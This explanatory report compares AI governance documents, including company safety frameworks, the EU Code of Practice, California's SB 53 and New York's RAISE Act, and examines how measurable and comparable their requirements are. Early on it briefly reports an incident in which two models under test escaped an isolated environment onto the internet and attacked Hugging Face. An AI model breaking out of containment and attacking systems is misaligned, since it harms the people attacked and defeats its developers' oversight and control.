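# What published AI safety standards and governance frameworks have in common

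## The documents and the bodies that write them

AI safety standards and governance frameworks are published documents that set out what AI developers must or should do to keep their systems from causing harm. Companies, governments, standards bodies and international organisations have issued many of them since 2019. Some have no legal force, while others rest on laws with fines that could reach billions of euros for the largest firms. Each document contains requirements, which are statements that a named party must or should do a stated thing, and similar requirements recur across the documents. This repetition suggests some agreement on which measures are necessary, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on who wrote the documents and on the consequences for developers who ignore them.

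### Frontier models and severe risk

Most of the detailed documents concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models on broad collections of data, and people use them for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions. Training produces the model weights, a huge set of numbers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals between a network's artificial neurons and so determine how it turns an input into an output. Theft of the weights is a safety problem as well as a commercial loss, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

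Frontier documents concentrate on severe risks rather than everyday harms such as a biased hiring tool. Three risks come up constantly. A model might give expert-level help to someone without training who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. It might break into computer systems, on a user's orders or with hardly any human direction. Or its developer might lose control of it, so that it acts in ways nobody intended and nobody promptly stops. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 combined cyberattack with loss of control. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, two models being tested in an isolated environment found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

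Two US state laws set numerical thresholds for severe harm. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. California's SB 53 has nearly the same definition, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

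The European Union's list of large-scale harms includes the same weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### Six kinds of document

The documents fall into six kinds, according to who wrote them, whom they address and what legal force they have. Ethical principles are the most general. The governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted theirs in 2019 as a statement of values for everyone who builds or runs AI. General management standards are more practical and almost as broad. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, and the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give any organisation a way to manage AI risks. Neither was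 written specifically for frontier developers.

A company safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its own models. The names vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but each company writes its own policy, applies it and can rewrite it.

Companies also make pledges to governments. The main one is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several continents made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Signatories promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework for severe risks.

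A code tied to a law goes a step further because companies benefit from signing it. The EU's AI Act places only a few, broadly worded duties on frontier developers, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts drafted the Code, and its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models. The last group consists of statutes that contain the frontier duties themselves, chiefly SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

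| Document | Author | Whom it covers | Since | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | OECD governments | Governments and organisations that build or run AI | May 2019 | No penalty |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | US standards agency | Any organisation that chooses to use it | January 2023 | No penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies ISO and IEC | Any organisation that adopts it | December 2023 | No certificate, or loss of one |
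| Company safety frameworks | Each developer | The developer itself | 2023 onwards | Nothing under the document itself; possible penalties under SB 53 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Governments and companies jointly | 20 signatory companies | May 2024 | Public criticism |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | July 2025 | The signatory must prove compliance another way; fines if it breaches the AI Act |
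| SB 53 | California Legislature | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | New York Legislature | The same limits, for models with a link to New York | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The line between voluntary and binding documents is less sharp than the table suggests. A company framework has no enforcement clause, but SB 53 obliges large developers to "implement, comply with" and publish one, in Gluck's summary of the statute. A Californian court could therefore penalise a company for breaking a promise it wrote itself. Older laws can also apply to such promises. California sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable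 Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were sound. The legal grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance. The claim about misleading statements can succeed without a court deciding whether the policies were good. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, CBS News reported.

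The EU Code is similarly half-binding. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that does not sign must still meet all its obligations under the AI Act, and has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### The legal position in December 2026

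The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. In the year between, signatories of the Code were treated leniently. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for intentional or negligent infringement at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, but left the general-purpose rules on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

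The Commission's AI Office has begun enforcement with formal requests for information, the first of which it sent on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release; the Commission has not named the recipients. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

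In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state has already opened a portal where large developers must register by that date. Illinois's comparable law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits.

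The federal government could still change this. It has tried to override state AI laws through a presidential order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of them is a statute. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November 2026, one of its two sponsors published an outline that would let more protective state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised text is not yet public.

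### Whom the binding rules cover

Lawmakers cannot easily write "the most capable models" into a statute, so they use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

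In both states, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new model and must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers, those above the revenue line, must publish a safety framework. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters, and exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

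The EU sets a lower threshold and has more discretion. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the category that triggers the heavier duties, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is still less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The FAQ mentions no minimum revenue, and open-source models in this category get no exemption.

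CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU presumption covers about eighteen models, while the American laws cover three, all from xAI and OpenAI. The Paypers, however, names Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. Both could be right, because the statute depends on how much computing power a developer has used, or intends to use, to train a model, and outsiders can only estimate that. As a result, nobody can tell from public data exactly which companies are covered.

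Compute is also a crude measure because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, which covered the expensive models. The EU can address the problem directly through its power of designation. California's process is slower. Under SB 53, a state department may recommend new definitions, but the Legislature has to adopt them before they take effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

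### How one document leads to another

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before the rules that now require them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and many more companies promised to do so in the Seoul commitments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index of these frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, a year and a half after the pledge, the index listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The only sanction available was to name the companies that had not kept their pledge.

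Statutes then made the same step compulsory for the largest developers and took other parts from earlier documents. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, and it remains in use although the order is no longer in force. The New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* presents the state's RAISE Act as building on the Californian law. Borrowing from California also made the Act milder. The bill first sent to the governor allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final figures.

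Voluntary documents also influence legal ones. A developer's framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a voluntary standard can become part of a legally required document without legislators voting on its contents. Companies also write proposals for legislators. In 2025, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework that it explicitly intended as a model for state or federal law. CSIS concludes that the documents evolved together, since many of the same experts and firms worked on several of them, and doubts that Europe simply exported its rules.

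Several groups have reason to compare these partly similar texts. OpenAI, for example, has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, is subject to SB 53, and must register in New York, so it needs to know where one procedure will satisfy several rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California but within 72 hours in New York. The texts also differ in which developers they cover. Meta has published a safety framework but is not listed as a signatory to the Code, while xAI has signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

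CSIS compared nine frameworks for a different purpose, to find a common core that Congress could adopt as national law. Outside observers want to know whether companies have kept their word, and METR says it collects the policies to make "dialogue, comparison, and critique" easier, without endorsing what is in them. A compliance officer, and perhaps a legislator, can work with broad resemblances between two texts, but an observer who wants to say that a company broke a promise needs wording exact enough to check.

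## What makes a requirement measurable, and when two requirements match

A requirement is measurable if an outsider with the relevant evidence could decide whether the developer met it. Its wording is exact enough for this when it specifies who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, what deadline or level they must meet, and what evidence would show that they did.

One clause of SB 53 comes close to the ideal. When a large frontier developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version on its website within 30 days, with a justification. The statute specifies the actor, act, trigger and deadline. Its text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies. The evidence is two dated web pages that anyone could save and compare. Only the word "material" leaves room for dispute, since a company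 might describe a loosened threshold as a clarification.

A requirement can be measurable even if the evidence is not public. Under the Code of Practice, developers send the EU's AI Office reports that few other people will read, so the Office can check some requirements that a journalist cannot. A careful comparison records whether each requirement can be checked and who could check it.

### Principles, aims and process requirements

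"AI should be safe" is a principle. It names no actor and no act, so no evidence could show that anyone had broken it.

An aim adds an actor and a direction. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. The text in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) gives no amount, date or standard of protection, so a company that hired one extra security engineer could claim to have kept the promise. The promise of "robust technical mechanisms" for marking AI-generated content has the same weakness. The promise of internal and external security testing is somewhat better because it specifies that the testing comes before release.

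A process requirement can pass all five parts of the test even if meeting it shows little about safety. For example, signatories of the Code must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. An inspector can easily verify this, but a developer could keep complete records about a dangerous model. There is still a good case for such rules, because investigators cannot reconstruct an incident from overwritten logs. However, the claim that record-keeping reduces injuries needs separate evidence.

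Numerical tests have a similar gap. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for AI models, and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. They warn that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. A rule that set a maximum toxicity score would therefore be measurable, but it might have no effect on harm outside the laboratory.

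### Hard cases

Few requirements are as easy to measure as the 30-day rule. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate". This includes being sufficiently robust against people who try to defeat them. Theglossary defines appropriate measures as those suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether they follow best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice means whatever the providers of such models accept as best at the time. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter. What counts as appropriate therefore depends partly on the opinion of a small group of companies, including the one being assessed, and can change without any amendment to the text.

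The argument for such wording is that a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. The Code also makes part of the duty checkable, because each signatory must describe its safety mitigations to the AI Office, explain how they meet the standard and state their limitations. The Office can check that the explanation exists, but must use judgement to decide whether it is good. The Code is more precise about the outside attackers that security measures must withstand, defining them as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A developer could test its security by hiring a team on roughly those terms to try to break in.

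"Regularly review" is easier to make measurable. The Seoul signatories promised to keep "continuously reviewing" their internal accountability and governance frameworks, but the promise has no interval, so nobody could show that a company had missed a review. SB 53 requires a review of the safety framework at least once a year. The Code requires an assessment every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to think that its framework is no longer adequate. An outsider can check the annual limit far more easily than the earlier trigger, which depends on what the company knew and how it interpreted that information. Even the annual limit can be hard to check from outside under SB 53, because a company has to update its framework only "as appropriate", and a review that leads to no change may leave no public record.

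Even a deadline in days can be hard to check, because it depends on when the clock starts. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they discover it. The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. An investigator with access to internal messages could establish either moment, but hardly anyone else could. Under both rules, a developer with poor monitoring can discover an incident late and still report it on time.

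Several documents require a company to set its own limit and keep to it. Under the Seoul commitments, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them, each signatory sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, does not develop or deploy a model that it cannot keep below them. It is easy to check that a company has set a threshold, but whether anyone can check that the company kept to it depends on how the company worded it. The Seoul text addresses this by stating that it "should be possible to assess" whether a company has breached its thresholds. The Code requires "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company cannot define only limits that it has already passed.

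SB 53 has no comparable rule on phrasing, but it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. These rules don't make the limit strict, because a company could set a threshold so high that it never breaches it, even when it measures honestly. All three documents also let companies revise their frameworks if they explain the change, so an observer has to judge conduct against the version in force at the time.

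### When two requirements match

Two requirements match at a coarse level when the same kind of actor must do the same kind of thing. They match at a fine level when all five parts agree, so that the same conduct satisfies both and the same evidence proves it. They match one way when meeting the stricter requirement also meets the looser one, but not vice versa.

California's SB 53 allows developers to comply with its incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule instead. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and a developer that chooses to follow a designated rule counts as complying with the state's. The match is one-way because the federal rule may be stricter than California's but not substantially weaker. The federal rule does not have to require a report to California, so the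 legislature decided that two rules can match even if the reports go to different recipients. Anyone who compares documents also decides which features must match, usually without writing the decision down.

The duty to have and publish a safety framework shows why this matters. The table lists the five parts of that duty for three documents.

| | Seoul commitments | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
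| Who acts | Companies that signed | Signatories with a model that poses systemic risk | Large frontier developers |
| What they do | Publish a safety framework for severe risks | Write, implement and update a framework; give the AI Office unredacted access | Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on ten listed topics |
| Trigger | Signing | Notifying the Commission about a model; placing it on the market | Meeting the statutory definition |
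| By when | The AI summit in France, February 2025 | Approved within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before market release; with the AI Office five business days after approval | From January 2026; review every year; material changes published within 30 days |
| Evidence | The published document | The AI Office's copy; the company's record of approval | The web page, with reasons for any redactions; the unredacted text, which the company keeps for five years |

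At the coarse level, the three agree that a frontier developer must have a written framework for managing severe risks and must show it to someone outside the company. CSIS's comparison is at about this level. It names public disclosure of the framework, "often in redacted form", as one of four pillars of frontier AI governance.

The documents agree less on who must be able to see the framework. Under the Code, signatories publish only a summary of their framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code without showing its framework to the public, but keeping it from the public would breach SB 53. Conversely, SB 53 lets a developer redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but a redacted copy would not satisfy the AI Office. The Seoul commitments let a company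 withhold information if it judges that disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society.

Deadlines and contents differ as well. The Seoul text sets one deadline for everyone, although the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, the same month as the deadline. Only the Code requires companies to complete the framework by a date before a model's release. It also requires them to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far, which is not among SB 53's ten topics.

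These requirements differ but do not conflict. A company that published its whole framework, approved it two weeks before each release and sent it promptly to the EU AI Office would meet most of what all three documents require, provided the framework also covered the contents each one lists. However, the documents do not all apply to the same companies. Meta has not signed the Code, so the commitment in the middle column of the table does not apply to it.

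### Four ways to compare documents

**Presence coding** records whether each document contains a given element. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) does this for nine elements in twelve company policies and briefly defines each element. The result fits on one page, and anyone can dispute an individual entry.

It does not show how strong each commitment is. METR counts both OpenAI and xAI as having capability thresholds. OpenAI's policy says the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The xAI passage METR quotes under the same heading describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize". Under the five-part test, that sentence contains no duty, although xAI's policy relies more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most. METR warns that some policies differ substantially,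 and it prints excerpts so readers can see how.

A **crosswalk** is a table that matches each clause of one document to the corresponding clauses of another, so readers can compare the wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) sets the Californian and New York laws side by side under headings such as scope and enforcement, with the key differences in red. NIST has published crosswalks for its own framework. Other crosswalks compare a code with company practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects relevant passages from companies' public documents for each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) sets measures from the Code beside five company frameworks.

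A table that takes its rows from one document, such as the Code, leaves out any safeguard that document omits, even if every company uses it. A passage can also be relevant to a measure without matching it, since it can cover the same subject and still fall well short of what the measure requires.

Crosswalks also go out of date quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (October 2025) showed California's law giving a state agency broader regulatory authority than New York's bill did. By January, after New York had amended its bill, the new chart showed direct rulemaking power in New York and only recommendations to the legislature in California. Stelling and colleagues used a draft with sixteen safety and security commitments, but the final chapter has ten, so a reader has to match the rows again before using the results.

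**Scoring against criteria** is meant to measure quality. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria, such as credibility, robustness and transparency, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Graders give a framework a mark from A to F on each criterion. They could do this through a survey of independent experts, a Delphi study (where experts grade, discuss the results and may then revise their grades) or an audit with access to confidential material. The nonprofit SaferAI has scored company frameworks.

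A grade reduces many judgements to one letter. The rubric lists among its limitations that different graders may give inconsistent marks and that its criteria are unweighted. According to the rubric, a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not be praiseworthy. There is no reason to think such a framework would keep anyone safe, yet it would average 3.6, between a B and a C, if an A is worth five points and an F zero.

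One alternative suggested in the rubric is to multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead of averaging them. The example would then score zero, which seems right, because credibility and robustness are the two criteria for effectiveness. The suggested formula also multiplies each score by a weight, but this scales every framework's total by the same constant and so cannot change the ranking. Making effectiveness count for more would require raising its score to a power.

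**Translation into a common unit** is the most ambitious method. If each document's limits came with a probability and a severity of harm, readers could tell which was stricter and by how much. Definitions of catastrophe show why this would be useful. The grading rubric defines a catastrophic risk as one that can cause 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, while SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 in people and 100 in money, yet presence coding would record "addresses catastrophic risk" for both.

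The documents seldom give the numbers, though. The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express these estimates as a percentage and a sum in euros or with a word such as "moderate". Google DeepMind defines one of its weapons thresholds by additional "expected harm" but gives no figure.

Somebody therefore has to do the conversion, and the assumptions enter there. Yu and colleagues give a worked case. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations in which such requests occur:

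calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Similar refusal rates can accompany very different rates of exposure to harmful content. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. But hateful requests are almost three times as common, so the estimated exposure is about 1 in 15,000 queries for hateful content and 1 in 90,000 for self-harm. The calculation leaves out severity and assumes that conversations in one public dataset are representative of conversations elsewhere. Errors are also easy to miss. In the paper's rows for violence and sexual content, the printed results do not follow from the printed inputs, apparently because the two prevalence figures were swapped, and the result for violence is more than seven times too high for its row. Results in a common unit look more exact than a yes or no, but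 they are only as reliable as the least reliable number used to calculate them.

### How the size of the unit changes the overlap

The number of shared requirements depends on what counts as one requirement. The Code's chapter can be counted as ten commitments, 32 measures or several hundred separate instructions. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset for testing whether AI systems follow rules, divides SB 53 into 166 rules and the EU AI Act into 1,245. METR uses nine elements to cover the twelve policies it examines.

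For example, the framework duty, counted as a single unit, appears in all three documents, so the overlap is complete. The table below divides it into six units.

| Requirement | Seoul | Code | SB 53 | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a written framework for severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Publish it, with or without redactions | Yes | Only if necessary | Yes | 2 |
| Review it at least every 12 months | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
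| Give an authority the unredacted text | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Complete it a set time before a model's release | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Publish reasons for material changes within 30 days | No | No | Yes | 1 |

Now only one requirement in six appears in all three documents, and three in six appear in at least two, although the texts haven't changed. Dividing the requirements further, for instance by requiring yearly reviews to start from the same date, would lower the overlap again. Someone could therefore choose large units to report consensus or small ones to report fragmentation, and the count would be correct either way.

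How a text is divided into units also changes how much each duty counts. If SB 53's framework duty is split into ten units, one for each topic, while its duty to report incidents remains one, then a percentage for the whole statute mostly describes frameworks. The right unit size probably depends on what the comparison is for. Anyone making a comparison can state the rule they used to divide the text and give the result at two unit sizes, so that readers can see how much the percentage changes.

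### Second coders and tagged collections

Even with a fixed unit and written definitions, people read the same clause differently. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues measured this variation. Teams at Georgetown and Purdue universities built AGORA. One annotator decides which of 77 thematic codes apply to each document, and a second reviews the work and discusses any disagreements with the first. To test this process, the team gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators.

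Agreement between the pairs averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual codes. These figures are consistent with raw agreement of about 91% on average and 71% for the worst code, on which the pairs disagreed about six of the 21 documents. In a table of twelve company policies, pairs would disagree on about one entry per row at the average rate and three or four at the worst. Each pair had already settled its internal disagreements, so a lone coder would presumably do worse. A difference between eight and nine policies out of twelve should not carry much weight unless a second person has coded the texts independently.

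Coders also need the original text. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer on SB 53 gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as "50 or more people", but the statute's threshold is more than 50. That error is trivial, but the explainer also lists mass harm, help with weapons, autonomous crime and evasion of control as four alternatives, whereas the statute requires mass harm that arises through one of the other three. A coder using the explainer would record a much broader law.

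Tagged collections make this work faster. AGORA's annotators now divide most documents into segments and tag each segment for the risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives and sectors it addresses, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. They tag only operative text, so statements of intent in a preamble get no tags. A researcher can pull out every segment tagged for evaluation and apply the five-part test to a few hundred passages instead of reading thousands of pages. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also scored more than 1,000 AGORA documents from 1 to 3 on how extensively they cover each of 24 kinds of risk, as *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes. Good coverage requires several sentences on a risk, so a strict duty stated in a single sentence would not qualify.

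A tag locates a passage but does not specify most of the five parts. AGORA's evaluation tag covers both text that requires evaluation and text that encourages it. Annotators also tag each segment without following cross-references, so they can miss part of a requirement in a document like the Code, which often splits a duty between measures. A second editor has not yet reviewed some records, including those for SB 53 and the Seoul commitments. AGORA lists the Seoul commitments as proposed and not yet enacted, but lists the White House commitments as enacted, although both are voluntary. A count restricted to enacted documents would therefore include the White House commitments and omit the Seoul ones.

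AGORA also leans towards recent American law and leaves out general laws not written for AI. California's case against OpenAI rests on such laws, so a search of AGORA would miss the duties that a court may enforce first.

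## What general AI principles and management standards share

Researchers began comparing AI governance documents when most were still statements of ethical principle. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalled that in early 2018 a new set of principles seemed to appear "every other day". She noticed that the same vocabulary recurred and wondered how similar the documents were. Two surveys, one by her team and a slightly earlier one from Zurich, examined that question.

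### Principles that recur

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out to collect every ethical guideline for AI they could find. They started from four web pages that listed them, ran six Google searches, followed up references, and kept adding new guidelines until 23 April 2019. This gave them 84 documents. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the 1,180 tags about ethical principles into eleven groups.

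| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Bias, equality, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, precaution, bodily integrity |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |
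| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but the five most common each appeared in more than half. Safety had no separate count and was included under non-maleficence, and the harms described in the guidelines were mainly discrimination, loss of privacy and physical injury. The figure of 60 therefore doesn't show that 60 organisations wanted developers to test for the severe risks that frontier documents address.

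In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) compared 36 prominent documents. They found 47 principles, which they grouped into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. They called these themes a "normative core" but noted that the documents interpreted the principles within them differently.

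The two teams read similar material and produced broadly similar lists, which is some evidence that the themes are in the material. But one team made safety its own theme and the other put it under avoiding harm, so even at this level, the amount of agreement on safety depends partly on how the coders categorized it.

The documents also came from a fairly narrow group of authors. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 guidelines in the Zurich survey, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Private companies issued the most, with 19, followed by government agencies with 18. Jobin and colleagues accepted only texts in five European languages and acknowledge that this may have skewed the results. The sample mostly covers wealthy countries, although their abstract describes a "global convergence".

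### What the shared words require

The guidelines agree much less on what somebody has to do. Most of those in the Zurich survey called for transparency, for example, but they differed on what a developer should disclose. Some called for disclosing source code, others the limitations of a system, the way it uses data, or simply the fact that AI is in use. Data protection authorities and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from companies.

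Responsibility was less clearly defined. Depending on the document, the responsible party was the developer, the designer, an institution or a whole industry, and the guidelines differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Jobin and colleagues' discussion of trust includes both guidelines that call for public trust in AI and one that warns against trusting it too much. Counting the documents that mention a topic doesn't distinguish between these positions.

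Some of the differences would lead to opposite decisions. Under some guidelines, developers should avoid harm in all circumstances, while under others they should balance risks against benefits. Both rules count towards non-maleficence, yet a developer with a useful but somewhat dangerous model would have to withhold it under the first and might release it under the second.

The principles fail nearly every part of the test of measurability when read as requirements. "AI systems should be transparent" does not specify who must disclose what, when or to whom. California law supplies such details by requiring developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A rule requiring them to publish their source code would also do so, but many companies that accept the first rule would probably refuse the second. Some guidelines made more specific recommendations, but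 Jobin and colleagues concluded that guidelines often failed to connect their principles to the actions needed to realise them.

General wording is defensible because a text written for hospitals, banks and toy makers alike can hardly specify a test or a deadline. Such a text may still put a subject on the agenda for later, more exact rules. The surveys are good evidence of which subjects organisations thought worth mentioning by 2019, but not of agreement on any particular safety measure.

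### The cycle behind the management standards

Management standards are more practical because they describe a procedure. ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing risk in any field, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's whole system for managing its AI, with risk as one component. NIST's framework divides similar work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

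All four are based on the same cycle. For example, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans first sets the context by defining what the chatbot is for, who will use it, which laws apply and how much risk the bank will accept. It also assigns responsibilities. Under ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, top management is accountable for managing the risk, and a separate oversight body checks that it does so.

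The bank then identifies what could go wrong, such as bad advice or a leak of account details. For each risk, it works out how likely and how serious the harm is, which the ISO vocabulary calls analysis. It then compares the result with the limit it set at the start, which the vocabulary calls evaluation.

If a risk is too high, the bank treats it, perhaps by cutting the chatbot off from account data, or by making a leak less likely or less damaging. It checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, treats it again. Once the chatbot is in use, the bank monitors it, and management periodically reviews the results and improves the process. When the bank finds a new risk, it repeats the cycle from the beginning for that risk.

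An auditor can check much of this from records, which should include a list of risks, a treatment plan, a named person in charge and minutes of the management review. In that respect the standards are far more measurable than the ethical principles. But they usually don't set an acceptable level of risk, because each organisation chooses its own tolerance. Two banks could both run the cycle correctly even if one accepts one seriously wrong answer in a hundred and the other accepts one in a million.

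### Reading a crosswalk row by row

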